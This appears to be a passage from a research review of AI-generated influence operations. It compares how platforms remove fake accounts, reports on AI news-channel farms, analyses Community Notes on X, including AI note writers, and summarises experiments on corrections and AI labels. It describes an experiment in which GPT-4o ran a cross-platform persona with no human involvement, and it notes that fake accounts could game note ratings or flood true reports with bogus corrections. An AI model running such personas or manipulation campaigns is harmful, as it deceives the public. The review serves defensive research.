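The researchers checked how much of the fake engagement was still online after four weeks and how many of the accounts were gone after five weeks. The last column of the table adds the removal rates for Overload's posts in spring 2025.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online | Overload posts removed, according to ISD |
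|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | Not studied |
| X | 82% | 43% | 73% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | Not studied |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | Over 90% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | Not studied |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | Not studied |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | Over 90% |

Platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts on average, compared with about 13% in the 2024 round of the same experiment. But removing an account did not always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, while Bluesky deleted more than half and left all of it. Likes from the deleted accounts therefore remained visible on Bluesky posts. If a feed treats such likes as a sign of interest, they may continue to boost those posts.

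The report gives two figures for remaining engagement on TikTok, 83.13% in its text and 68.13% in its table. The table's figure fits better with the report's statement that TikTok was among the three platforms that improved most since 2024, when 99.85% remained. However, that statement is about an overall score with several parts, so it does not settle which figure is right. TikTok did slightly better than VKontakte if the figure is 68.13%, but worse than Facebook if it is 83.13%.

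On either figure, TikTok looks much weaker here than it did against Overload. It removed over 90% of that known campaign's posts but only 4% of the accounts that delivered fake engagement. Part of the gap may exist because posts and supporting accounts are different targets, and publicity probably explains some of it. TikTok told WIRED that it had already removed the accounts in CheckFirst and Reset Tech's study. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues sent it a sample of their manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts and left it on the others. Overload also tags journalists and fact-checkers in its posts, which makes it unusually easy to notice. A quieter operation that no researcher has reported may face much less enforcement than Overload's removal rates suggest.

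User reports made little difference. Five weeks after the purchases, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them. X removed only 2.5%, but it had already deleted most of the accounts itself, and the rest were presumably the hardest for its systems to recognise.

The team posted equal amounts of AI-generated and manually created content on each platform and bought the same engagement for both. The fake engagement arrived faster for AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, and faster for manual posts on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers suggest that the last three platforms may be better at spotting automated AI content. Delivery speed is indirect evidence of that, since it also depends on the sellers. The results show no general advantage for either kind of post.

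#### Advertising

The researchers also ran advertisements from inauthentic accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. For €130, they got 206,234 views and 200 likes, or about one like per thousand views. In the formula for reach, an advertisement buys a first audience directly, so an account without followers can still reach people. The low number of likes suggests that very few viewers cared, but it does not show that they ignored the message, since people rarely like advertisements.

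The team then bought fake comments for the advertisements, and the platforms differed far more than they had on ordinary posts. After 72 hours, Instagram showed 340% of the number ordered, X about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. TikTok therefore kept fake comments off advertisements but left most purchased engagement on ordinary posts, a difference that a single score for its enforcement would hide.

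#### A persona that ran itself

In another test, the researchers created an AI persona that looked the same on every platform. Software then wrote its posts with OpenAI's GPT-4o, made matching images and videos, and published them without further human involvement. This worked on all the platforms tested.

The test measured only output, so it leaves open whether any real person followed the persona or believed it was human. The result means that an operation can now add a platform with very little extra work, so a presence on seven sites no longer indicates a large staff.

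In the same report, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, analyzed 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and classified 22% as inauthentic. Cyabra says that newer fake accounts spend less time promoting one another and more time commenting under posts by journalists and influencers. Bots used the same tactic in Telegram channels. Cyabra used its own detection system, and the report gives no figure for how many people read the comments.

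The experiment did not include Telegram, WhatsApp or any other messaging app, so it offers no evidence about broadcast channels, forwarding limits or end-to-end encryption. Apart from the advertisements, it tested how well platforms remove fake activity, not how many real people that activity attracts, because purchased likes come from accounts the seller controls.

### AI-made news on YouTube

A network of YouTube channels gives a better idea of how large an audience a feed can supply. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, from March 2026, describes 26 channels in English and Russian that imitated news outlets. The channels used synthetic voices, and five had AI-generated presenters behind digital news desks. One channel had left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions. Most stories followed real events,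 but some were invented, such as one claiming that a Russian strike had destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

Together, the channels had 1,965,892 subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, or over 900 views per subscriber. DFRLab concludes that YouTube's recommendations probably brought some channels viewers who weren't subscribed. That is likely, because a channel watched only by its subscribers would need each of them to watch hundreds of videos.

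The total is a rough guide, though. One channel accounts for more than a billion of the views, and the smallest had 13 subscribers. Some accounts are years old, the oldest from 2007. Their owners may have turned them into AI content farms only in 2025, so some views could be of earlier videos. Only YouTube and the channels' owners can see how many views came from recommendations, searches or links.

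This was probably commercial spam. DFRLab does not attribute the network to a state and describes its content as designed to farm views. Several channels switched topics together from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine, and some later to Iran, which suggests the owners were looking for popular topics more than pursuing a consistent political aim. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not tell whether the owners earned money from them. The network was coordinated and deceptive, but nobody has shown that its owners were trying to shape opinion, so it does not clearly meet the definition of an influence operation. Viewers still saw false war reports, and a propagandist could use the same format.

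The figures for TikTok are similar. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) examined 354 automated accounts. Their roughly 43,000 posts, mostly AI-made, drew 4.5 billion views, or about 105,000 per post. The accounts posted in volume to test what the algorithm would promote, which is the strategy the models predicted would work on a platform with a feed.

Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026) looked at more political material, from 550 accounts that posted AI-generated videos of supposed protests. More than 5,800 videos got over 89 million views, an average of about 15,000 each. The people running the accounts did it for money, which they made through TikTok's rewards programme or by selling accounts that had gained followers. Such sales could connect spam to influence operations, because a political buyer would get a real audience without having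 to build one.

Feeds favour misleading content more on some platforms than on others. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 1* (2025) compared the visibility of accounts that repeatedly share misinformation with that of credible accounts. The misinformation accounts had an advantage of about eight times on YouTube, seven on Facebook, five on Instagram and X, and two on TikTok. They had no advantage on LinkedIn, which also has a recommendation feed. The study covers human-made as well as AI-generated misinformation, and the advantage may partly reflect what each platform's users like. Still, it suggests that the presence of a feed is not enough to predict how visible an operation's posts will be.

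### Graphika's case for low engagement

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed known operations, including Overload, and reached a very different conclusion from the one those view counts suggest. They found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production but that quality stayed low. Judging by engagement, the operations had little success with real audiences.

Overload fits this description well. Its monthly output rose almost fourfold, yet ISD found little sign that real people responded. For most of the other operations, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy do not compare engagement before and after the operators adopted AI. They therefore give good evidence that large amounts of AI content often fail, but weaker evidence about whether AI made any particular operation more or less successful.

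Low engagement doesn't always mean a small audience. The "Shadow Play" operation used at least 30 YouTube channels to post pro-China videos, and the channels drew 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Another set of channels used AI-generated celebrity voices to praise India and gained views without gaining likes or comments. Either many of these views were fake, or many people watched without responding, in which case the channels had considerable reach, whatever viewers thought of the videos.

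The same ambiguity affects "CopyCop", a Russian operation that runs imitation news sites. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that its posts received minimal engagement, but also that the French agency VIGINUM judged its visibility to be very high. Both can be true, since visibility is closer to reach, and posts can reach many people without interesting them.

Results can also differ for related operations on the same platform. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025), which covers the Russian operations Doppelganger and Undercut, found at least 24 TikTok accounts whose videos, often with AI-generated narration, had millions of views. When Graphika monitored Undercut-linked accounts on TikTok and X around Moldova's election in September 2025, the AI-generated content did not appear to gain traction. TikTok had a recommendation feed in both cases,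 so the difference could have come from the topic, the quality of the videos, the number of fake views or TikTok's enforcement.

### How much enforcement explains

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all allow public replies and recommend posts from strangers, but in the NATO centre's experiment, the share of fake accounts they removed ranged from 4% to 82%. A platform's visible features are therefore a poor guide to its enforcement. Comparing TikTok with X to learn about feeds also means comparing different levels of enforcement, since TikTok left 96% of the fake accounts in place and X left 18%.

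Enforcement can also change quickly on one platform. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* reports that Meta publicly named a group of accounts on X in November 2023, and that by mid-February 2024 X had removed only one account from the network attributed to Russia. In early 2025, X removed about a fifth of the Overload posts that ISD sampled, but that spring it removed nearly three-quarters. X had replies, reposts, a feed and Community Notes throughout, so their presence cannot explain the change.

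But Overload's real audience on X was already tiny before the removals increased. In the first quarter of 2025, only one of the 135 items spread widely even though most of its posts stayed online, so deletion does not explain the small audience. X could have shown the other items to fewer people, which outsiders cannot see, but the simpler explanation is that the accounts had few real followers and the videos were unconvincing.

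Removal rates also don't show when posts were removed, and late removal prevents few views. TikTok demoted the 13 Overload accounts after they had drawn three million views. Even if a platform removes more than 90% of an operation's posts, they can still reach a large audience if it acts late. Neither ISD nor the NATO centre reports how many views posts had when they disappeared.

YouTube's weak enforcement and strong feed both seem to have helped the channels in DFRLab's network reach a large audience. Twenty-three of the 26 channels were still active when DFRLab published its study, and similar new ones appeared as others became unavailable. Weak enforcement gave the channels time to collect views, but time alone would not have brought them an audience on that scale, as illustrated by the Overload posts that stayed up on X but went unread.

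Enforcement probably explains most of the difference between platforms in how long fake accounts and their posts survive. It explains less of the difference in how many people see them, which seems to depend more on whether a feed recommends the content or a popular account shares it. This is a judgement from uneven evidence, since no study here measured real viewers on every platform or varied enforcement while holding platform features constant.

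It also applies only to social networks with feeds. The Overload researchers counted more than 600 channels on Telegram, but there is no removal rate for those channels to compare with the rates for X, TikTok and Bluesky.

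## Observational studies of notes and replies on X

Researchers who compare platforms cannot easily separate the effect of a feature from the effect of how a company enforces its rules. They can avoid this problem by comparing similar posts on one platform, some corrected and some not. X is well suited to this because it publishes every proposed Community Note, the ratings and the code that scores them. The studies that use these data cover misleading posts of all kinds and don't separate out those from influence operations. Their results apply to operations only if an operation's posts spread much as other misleading posts do.

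### How X decides which notes to show

An enrolled contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. At first only other contributors can see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0.

X does not simply average these ratings. Its algorithm uses past ratings to estimate each rater's viewpoint, which in practice corresponds closely to being on the political left or right. It then breaks each rating down roughly like this:

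rating ≈ average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose 40 left-leaning raters call a note about a senator helpful and ten right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. The note has 80% approval, but its helpfulness score stays low because X attributes most of that support to the raters' viewpoints. If 15 raters from each side approve of the note, their viewpoints don't explain the approval, so the score rises. Once the score passes a threshold, X shows the note to everyone beneath the post.

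Under simple majority voting, the larger or better-organised side could decide which corrections appear, and an influence operation could use a few hundred fake accounts to approve its own notes. The agreement rule makes this harder because the accounts would need convincing rating histories on both sides.

Most notes never appear. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, reports that X showed 8.9% of human-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X rated another 4.1% unhelpful, and 79.5% stayed in the "Needs More Ratings" category.

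Some of these notes do lack ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that 54% of the notes in this category have fewer than ten ratings, the effective minimum for display. Other notes have dozens of ratings, but a filter holds them back because their support comes mainly from one side. ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished. Influence operations often focus on such events, so this filter, which protects notes from manipulation, probably also leaves many of the operations' posts without a published note.

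### How much a note reduces a post's spread

To measure the effect of a note, researchers have to estimate how far the same post would have spread without it. Simply comparing posts with and without displayed notes would suggest that notes help falsehoods spread. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, the median post with a displayed note had 432 reposts, compared with 258 for posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Popular posts probably attract more raters, which makes a note more likely to appear.

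X ran a randomised test when it introduced the programme and reported that notes made users 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. The test measured individual decisions, which do not translate directly into reach, because a user who does not repost a post also does not pass it on to their followers, whether those followers are in the treatment or the control group.

#### Synthetic controls

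Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts for which someone proposed a note between March and June 2023. They recorded each post's views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes for three weeks. Notes appeared on 6,757 of the posts.

For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts that never received a visible note:

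estimated reposts without the note = w₁ × reposts of post 1 + w₂ × reposts of post 2 + …

The researchers chose the weights so that the average closely matched the noted post's history until the note appeared. After that, the average estimates how the post would have spread without the note. If the average gains another 1,000 reposts and the noted post gains 540, the note has cut later reposts by 46%. As a check, the researchers treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour.

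| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Views, which matter most for reach, fell least. The average post with a note got 2.73 million views, and the researchers estimate it would have got 2.89 million without one. In the reach formula, a note lowers R because fewer readers share the post, but X still shows the post to the author's followers and to other users through the feed.

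Noted posts spread through shorter chains of reposts than unnoted posts that grew by a similar amount, but their repost trees were just as broad. This also fits the idea that notes have more influence on people who receive a post through several reposts than on the author's own followers. If so, notes do less to limit the spread of posts from an operation that already has a loyal following than from one that depends on strangers.

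#### Difference-in-differences

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) is the other major study, and the published version of the 2024 preprint that estimated a 62% cut in later reposts. The researchers collected 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, which had been reposted more than 431 million times in total. They matched posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposting changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences.

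Suppose that reposts of posts with notes fall from 100 an hour to 30, while reposts of matched posts without notes fall from 100 to 77 over the same hours. The matched posts indicate that reposting would have slowed to 77 an hour anyway, so the note's effect is a 61% cut, from 77 to 30. This calculation assumes that reposting would have slowed at the same rate in both groups without notes. Chuai and colleagues found only negligible differences between the groups' trends before the notes appeared, which supports that assumption.

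In one observational study, notes on X reduced later reposts by an estimated 61.2%. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour after a note appeared to 67.4% in the twelfth. It was smaller for political posts and for accounts with many followers.

#### Why the estimates differ

The estimates of 46.1% and 61.2% differ mostly because they cover different periods. According to the preprint, notes cut later reposts by about 25% in the programme's first month and by about 70% after 21 months. Slaughter and colleagues studied an early four-month period, for which Chuai and colleagues' estimates range from 45.6% to 55.2%. The two different methods therefore produce similar estimates for similar posts.

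The two studies also agree that notes prevent only a small part of a post's total spread. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced reposts over the first 36 hours by 14.9% on average, close to the 11.6% that Slaughter and colleagues found. The effect is small because notes appear late. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but noted posts got half of their 36-hour reposts within 6.25 hours.

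Slaughter and colleagues found that notes attached within about 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 24.9%, while notes attached after 47 hours or more cut them by 0.1%. In the group with the latest notes, views and replies grew faster than they would have without a note, possibly because the note drew attention to an old post. Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%.

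Even the lifetime figures describe only posts that received a note. In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, 16.9% of posts with a proposed note received one. If the posts had been equally popular, an 11.6% cut in reposts for about one in six of them would mean roughly 2% fewer reposts across the sample. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because noted posts tend to be more popular, but the calculation leaves out misleading posts for which nobody proposed a note.

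#### Deletions

Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a note raises the odds of deletion by 94.3%. In the preprint's data, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note and 9.8% of posts without one.

INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026) reports that a separate study found the same tendency. According to the University of Rochester, users deleted their posts mainly because they worried about their reputation. The operator of a fake account has much less reason to worry, so notes probably cause fewer deletions in influence operations. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in real users' later misleading posts after a correction.

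### Replies arrive within minutes

Notes are slower than replies because a contributor has to write them and others have to agree on them. In Zhang, Shi and colleagues' *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2026), the median misleading post got its first fact-checking comment after 0.1 hours, or six minutes. The median time until someone wrote a note was 9.7 hours, and the note still needed ratings before the public could see it.

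The researchers analysed 2.2 million direct comments on 1,841 posts that contributors had written notes about. They counted a comment as fact-checking if it disputed the post and gave a reason or evidence. "Fake news!" did not qualify, but pointing out that someone had altered a photo did. A language model labelled 50,000 comments, and the researchers used those labels to train a smaller model to label the rest. By this measure, 15.1% of the comments were fact-checking comments, and 99.4% of the posts had at least one before anyone wrote a note.

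The six-minute figure depends on the accuracy of the smaller model. The model agreed with human judges on 91% of 100 test comments, but only 15 of the 100 were fact-checking comments, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 85%. With about 1,200 comments per post on average, a single early comment wrongly flagged as fact-checking could make the first correction seem to arrive much sooner than it did.

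In the same study, the researchers ran the model on 100 posts that had no notes or requests for notes, and under 79% of them it detected a fact-checking comment made within two hours. People dispute true posts too, and the model makes mistakes, so one early objection is weak evidence that a post is false. The number of objections is more informative. By the time contributors usually wrote a note, posts that later displayed one had a median of 15.5 fact-checking comments, compared with four for the posts without notes.

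In a second, stricter test, the researchers searched for comments that linked to a fact-checking site and found 1,734, under 359 of the 1,841 posts. Only about half came before the first note. Quick objections therefore appear in replies hours before notes do, but replies with a published fact-check have much less of a lead and are missing from most posts.

This is still the best available measure of what a platform loses when readers cannot reply. On X, an objection could appear six minutes after a post, before nearly all of the post's spread had happened. On a WhatsApp channel or a Telegram channel with closed comments, nobody can post that objection where other readers will see it.

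However, Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether early comments reduced a post's spread or increased it by signalling interest to the feed. The main sample also includes only posts that received notes, and the comments may have helped prompt those notes. Misleading posts that nobody challenged are missing, so the figures probably overstate how reliably users correct falsehoods.

The number of fact-checking comments rose closely with a post's popularity, so a post by a new fake account with 30 readers may well get none, though it also does little harm. The model also detects comments that try to correct a post, whether or not the correction is accurate. Zhang and colleagues warn that people could flood a true report of a violent event with confident comments calling it fake. The automated accounts in Telegram comment sections could do the same on X, and readers would have trouble telling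 them from honest fact-checkers.

### AI-generated posts in the notes data

Notes often mention that an image or video is AI-generated, so researchers can use them to find such posts. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) used a language model to analyze the notes on 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025. Each post had a note that raters had found helpful. Notes identified AI-generated content in 7.33% of the posts.

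AI-generated misleading posts got 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than other misleading posts. Part of the difference came from what the posts contained and who published them. For example, AI-generated posts were more often about entertainment and more often included a picture or video. After the researchers accounted for these and other factors, the advantage shrank to 12% for views, 16% for reposts and 19% for likes. They could not establish that AI caused the remaining difference, since an especially striking idea might attract readers no matter how it was illustrated.

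The AI-generated posts came from newer accounts with fewer followers on average, a mean of about 596,000 compared with 882,000 for the others. A few enormous accounts inflate both averages, but these are still not the new accounts with almost no followers that appear in many of OpenAI's reports.

A second dataset, CONVEX, extends to January 2026. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, used it to compare AI-generated media with edited media and with real images or videos that had a false caption. They called a post viral if its total of likes, replies and reposts was in the top 1% for that month, and calculated:

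virality share = a category's share of viral posts ÷ its share of all posts

A value of 1 means that a category goes viral as often as its size would suggest. AI-generated images averaged 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25, while real images with false captions averaged 0.91. AI-generated posts drew relatively more likes, and posts with falsely captioned real images drew relatively more replies and reposts. Likes do not share a post directly, though they may lead the feed to recommend it.

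#### Virality and believability

These results seem to contradict the case reports, in which most AI-generated posts had almost no audience. Selection probably explains the difference. A post that three people have seen will not attract the ten or so raters a note needs, so Drolsbach and colleagues could not include posts that almost no one saw. Their study compares AI-generated posts with other posts only among those that people noticed, and it does not measure how often AI-generated posts get noticed.

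Both datasets also cover mainly pictures and videos. CONVEX contains nothing else, and only about one in eight of the AI-generated posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data had no media. Contributors can spot a distorted hand in an image, but they usually cannot show that a language model wrote a comment. The findings therefore have little bearing on operations that use AI mainly for text.

Posts can go viral without fooling people. Some people may have known the AI-generated content was fake and enjoyed it anyway. A language model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others, and human judges largely agreed with its ratings in a check on pairs of posts. But nobody asked the people who had liked or shared the posts what they believed.

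#### Slower notes, easier agreement

Contributors were slower to write notes about AI-generated media. In CONVEX, the median first note came after 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for falsely captioned ones. Once someone had written a note, raters were more likely to agree on it. They reached a verdict on at least one note for about 36% of the AI-generated videos, compared with 30% in each of the other categories.

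The advantage almost disappears for images. AI-generated images reached a verdict in 30.5% of cases, edited images in 30.4% and falsely captioned ones in 28.4%. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI-generated content still has visible flaws that raters can check for themselves, and that notes increasingly cite AI tools as evidence. Many link to an analysis by Grok, the chatbot built into X.

Both advantages may fade. All six automatic detectors tested on images from 2023 to 2025 were worse at recognising newer fakes. One caught about 75% of AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. If human raters have the same difficulty, they will find it harder to agree about new images.

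### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has also allowed AI programs to write notes. Outside developers can build these programs, which must pass automatic checks for working links, abusive language and opinionated wording before raters see their notes. The programs receive posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or in other ways, such as by asking Grok whether a claim is true. Human contributors still rate every note, and programs whose notes do well may write more, up to 500 a day. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a later system in which Grok drafts a note and contributors help refine it.

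#### Are AI notes better?

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the best comparison of AI and human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes more favourably on average. Among raters in the centre, the average AI note got 90% helpful ratings, compared with 77% for the average human note.

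X nevertheless displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later, because the program had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. They received a median of 22 ratings, while human notes received 51, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the display rates were almost identical, at 27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human ones.

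The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It could search the web for evidence about a vaccine claim but had no specialised tool for recognising a synthetic image. This may be the study's most relevant weakness for AI-generated propaganda.

R Street's figures look much better for AI. Over seven months, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and only 8.9% of human notes. But the AI writers chose from posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post. In Li and Bakker's study, X also displayed 18% of people's notes on flagged posts, about twice the general rate for human notes. Much of the AI advantage in R Street's data may therefore come from the choice of posts rather than better writing.

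Raters also complained that many AI notes were unnecessary, giving this reason for about half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes in R Street's data. For example, one AI note correctly identified a meme character's origin but missed that the post was a joke.

#### The shortage of agreement

AI can write notes faster than people can rate them. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* reported in November 2025 that well over three-quarters of recent notes, by people and AI alike, were still unrated. R Street found that 71.5% of AI notes still had the status "Needs More Ratings".

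The R Street Institute argues that this hides a lot of useful work. It estimates that 7,040 AI notes simply lacked ratings, and that 6,193 of them would have appeared if raters had reached them. This assumes that these notes were as good as those that got a verdict. That is doubtful, since raters may have skipped them because the posts were obscure or the notes seemed pointless. The polarisation filter held back the other 15,000 or so AI notes in the category, by the same breakdown. More ratings would probably not help most of those, because their support came mainly from one political side.

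Ratings also take time. When raters reached a verdict on a note, the median delay after it was written was about six hours, for notes by people and programs alike. In the earlier study, noted posts got half of their reposts within 6.25 hours. At that pace, even a note that an AI wrote the moment a post went up would miss about half of the post's reposts.

AI writers have still increased the number of corrections that people see. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the AI writers arrived. Among posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had only AI-written notes. The researchers think these posts would otherwise have had no note, although some contributors may have skipped posts that an AI had already covered. Even so, most of the false election claims in NewsGuard's midterm count had no note.

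A wrong note can also spread before raters reject it. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note that misdated a new MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. X never displayed the note to the public, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them that he later deleted. An influence operation could use a draft note in the same way to discredit real footage.

One program, run by X's own team, now writes most AI notes. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. X has published the program's code, and the program must follow the same rules as outside writers. Human raters can reject a biased note, but if the program's selection of posts is biased, they cannot correct that unless someone else writes the missing notes.

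## Experiments on corrections, labels and resharing

X's public data include reposts, ratings and deletions, but not what readers believed. To learn whether a correction changes minds, researchers have to ask people and choose at random who sees the correction. Random assignment removes the influence of factors, such as popularity, that normally determine which posts get corrected. With enough participants, the groups differ on average only in what they saw, so the group without a correction shows what the other group would have believed without one, which observational studies have to estimate.

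Most of these experiments are online surveys in which participants look at mock posts for a few minutes. A survey has no network for a false post to spread through, and no operator who can delete the correction or send 20 accounts to argue with it. Participants usually see each claim once, while an influence operation may repeat its claim for months. The results are good evidence of how a correction affects someone who reads it, but weaker evidence of how a reply function or a label affects a whole platform.

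### Corrections in replies

Replies matter most in encrypted apps, where notes are not possible. Badrinathan and Chauchard (2023), in *“I Don't Think That's True, Bro!”*, tested them on about 5,100 people in India, using nine mock WhatsApp threads in which one user passed on a rumour and another answered. Chowdhury (2020), in *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?*, describes an early version of the study, which recruited Hindi speakers through Facebook. In the control group, the second user wrote only "thank you". In the other groups, the answer ranged from simple disbelief to a fact-check from a named source, such as AltNews or the Times of India.

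The corrections substantially reduced belief in the rumours, and a message that only expressed doubt worked about as well as a sourced fact-check. The researchers therefore suggested that WhatsApp add a button for expressing doubt. Honest users could then object without writing a rebuttal, but fake accounts could also press the button, and the researchers did not test that.

Badrinathan also worked on a later study with less encouraging results. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, surveyed 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in March 2021. Participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. In two of the three groups, a short comment from another user corrected four of the false posts, either with or without a link to a news organisation's fact-check. Participants rated each claim's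 accuracy and their willingness to share the post, both from 0 to 3.

| Country | Change in belief, no link | Change in belief, with link | Change in willingness to share, no link | Change in willingness to share, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

Only the two Indian results with a link are statistically significant. But every figure is negative, and each group had only about 330 people per country, so small real effects could easily have been statistically insignificant. The corrections had no detectable effect on belief in uncorrected posts, whether true or false.

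The British participants had little false belief to correct. The published percentages imply that they rated the uncorrected false claims at about 0.85 on average, below "not very accurate", while Brazilians and Indians rated them at about 1.5. That helps explain why the British effects were tiny, but not why the Indian ones were also small.

The choice of control group may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Altay and colleagues compared a correction with no comment. Badrinathan and Chauchard compared it with "thank you", which readers could take to mean that the other user believed the rumour. If the thanks made the rumour more credible, the difference between the groups reflects both that boost and the correction's effect. The earlier study also used rumours on many subjects, while the later one dealt only with COVID-19, a year into the pandemic, when many people had probably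 made up their minds. And a reply is easier to notice in a two-message conversation than under a Facebook post.

The studies agree more closely on the effect of linking to a source. Altay and colleagues found, across all three countries, no significant advantage for comments with a link, although in India the estimated effect on belief was twice as large with one. Readers can therefore do some good by objecting even without a fact-check to link to, which matters because objections on X usually appear hours before notes do.

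However, few people may read the objection. In the invented Telegram channel used earlier, 10% of viewers opened the comments. If a correction lowered belief by 0.16 points among those viewers and had no effect on anyone else, average belief among all viewers would fall by only 0.016 points. Closing the comments would then do very little harm to an honest audience on any one post, though the harm could add up over hundreds of posts.

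Neither study mixed corrections with comments that supported the falsehood, so the results may not hold in places like the Telegram channels of occupied Ukraine.

The effects on sharing also look small compared with those of Community Notes, but they come from survey answers about sharing, while the Community Notes effects are on actual reposts. A note also has its own place beneath the post, while a comment competes for attention with all the other comments.

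### AI labels on images

An AI label identifies an image as AI-generated but doesn't indicate whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether users distinguish between the two. In April 2025 they showed 24 mock posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. The posts combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. One false post used an AI image of migrants storming a hospital in Birmingham, while a true one used an AI image to report that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series.

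One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI image. In a third group, a third of the AI images lacked a label and a third of the human-made images carried one by mistake. Labels had these effects:

- **False claims with AI images:** participants correctly rejected 84.9% of posts with a label and 82.1% of those without one.
- **True claims with AI images:** participants believed them less when labels were in use.
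- **False claims with human-made images:** participants believed them more when labels were in use.
- **True claims with human-made images:** labels made no detectable difference.

The intended benefit was therefore that about three more people in every hundred rejected a fake, which most people already rejected without the label. Participants seem to have treated "AI-generated" as "false" and the lack of a label as "true".

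To see whether labels improved judgement overall, the researchers used a measure of sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims at the same rate has a sensitivity of zero. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For example, a person who accepted 42% of the true claims would score 0.47 if they accepted 25% of the false ones, and 0.41 if they accepted 27%. The drop is tiny and barely statistically significant, but the labels did not make people better at telling true claims from false ones.

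#### Fakes without a label

Participants who saw some AI images without a label did worse on the false claims that used those images than participants who saw correct labels throughout. This comparison does not establish whether labels on other posts make an unlabelled fake more believable. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested that in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Participants saw six AI images and six real news photos and judged whether each event had happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

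A label reduced an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.27 standard deviations. Unlabelled images gained about a fifth as much, or roughly 0.05. That is a small gain for each image, but it applies to every image the platform misses. If these effects stayed the same at any level of coverage, the average AI image would become less believable only if the platform labelled more than one in six:

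0.27 × share labelled = 0.054 × share not labelled, when the share labelled is 1/6

The real threshold is probably lower, because people who rarely see a label have less reason to infer anything from its absence. Even above the threshold, honest users who disclose their use of AI lose credibility, while an operator who avoids the label gains some.

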